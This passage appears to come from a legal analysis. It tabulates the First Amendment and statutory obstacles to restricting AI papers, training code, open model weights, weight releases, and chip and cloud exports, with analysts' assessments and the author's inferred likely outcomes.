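The last column contains inferences from the cases and statutes discussed above. No court has ruled on any of these measures as applied to frontier AI models.

| Restriction | Main legal obstacle | Legal analysts' assessments | Likely result (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or classifying AI papers | Prior restraint; no clear statute | Mark: needs an act of Congress and hard evidence of harm | Fails, except perhaps for specific weapons instructions |
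| Licensing training code | Code is often speech, and the harm is indirect | Mark and Scher: the First Amendment probably protects it | Probably fails |
| Banning all open weights | Covers many harmless models | Thorlin: only a "narrow path" for regulating open weights | Fails if weights get any First Amendment protection |
| Banning weights with tested dangerous capabilities | Tests may depend on the content of answers; agency authority is uncertain | Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein: passes. Paradis: strict scrutiny | Good chance if Congress passes it and no equal model is already public |
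| Licensing the release of weights | Official discretion, delay and lack of court review | Vagle: build in First Amendment protections | Reasonable chance under a new statute; poor under ECRA alone |
| Secrecy conditions on government-funded work | The government cannot use funding to control unrelated speech | — | Passes if limited to the funded work |
| Security rules for unpublished weights | Statutory authority | — | Probably passes, but does not stop publication |
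| Controls on chips and cloud services | Authority over remote access is disputed | Khawam: controls can work at the right chokepoints | Chip controls pass; cloud controls are less certain |
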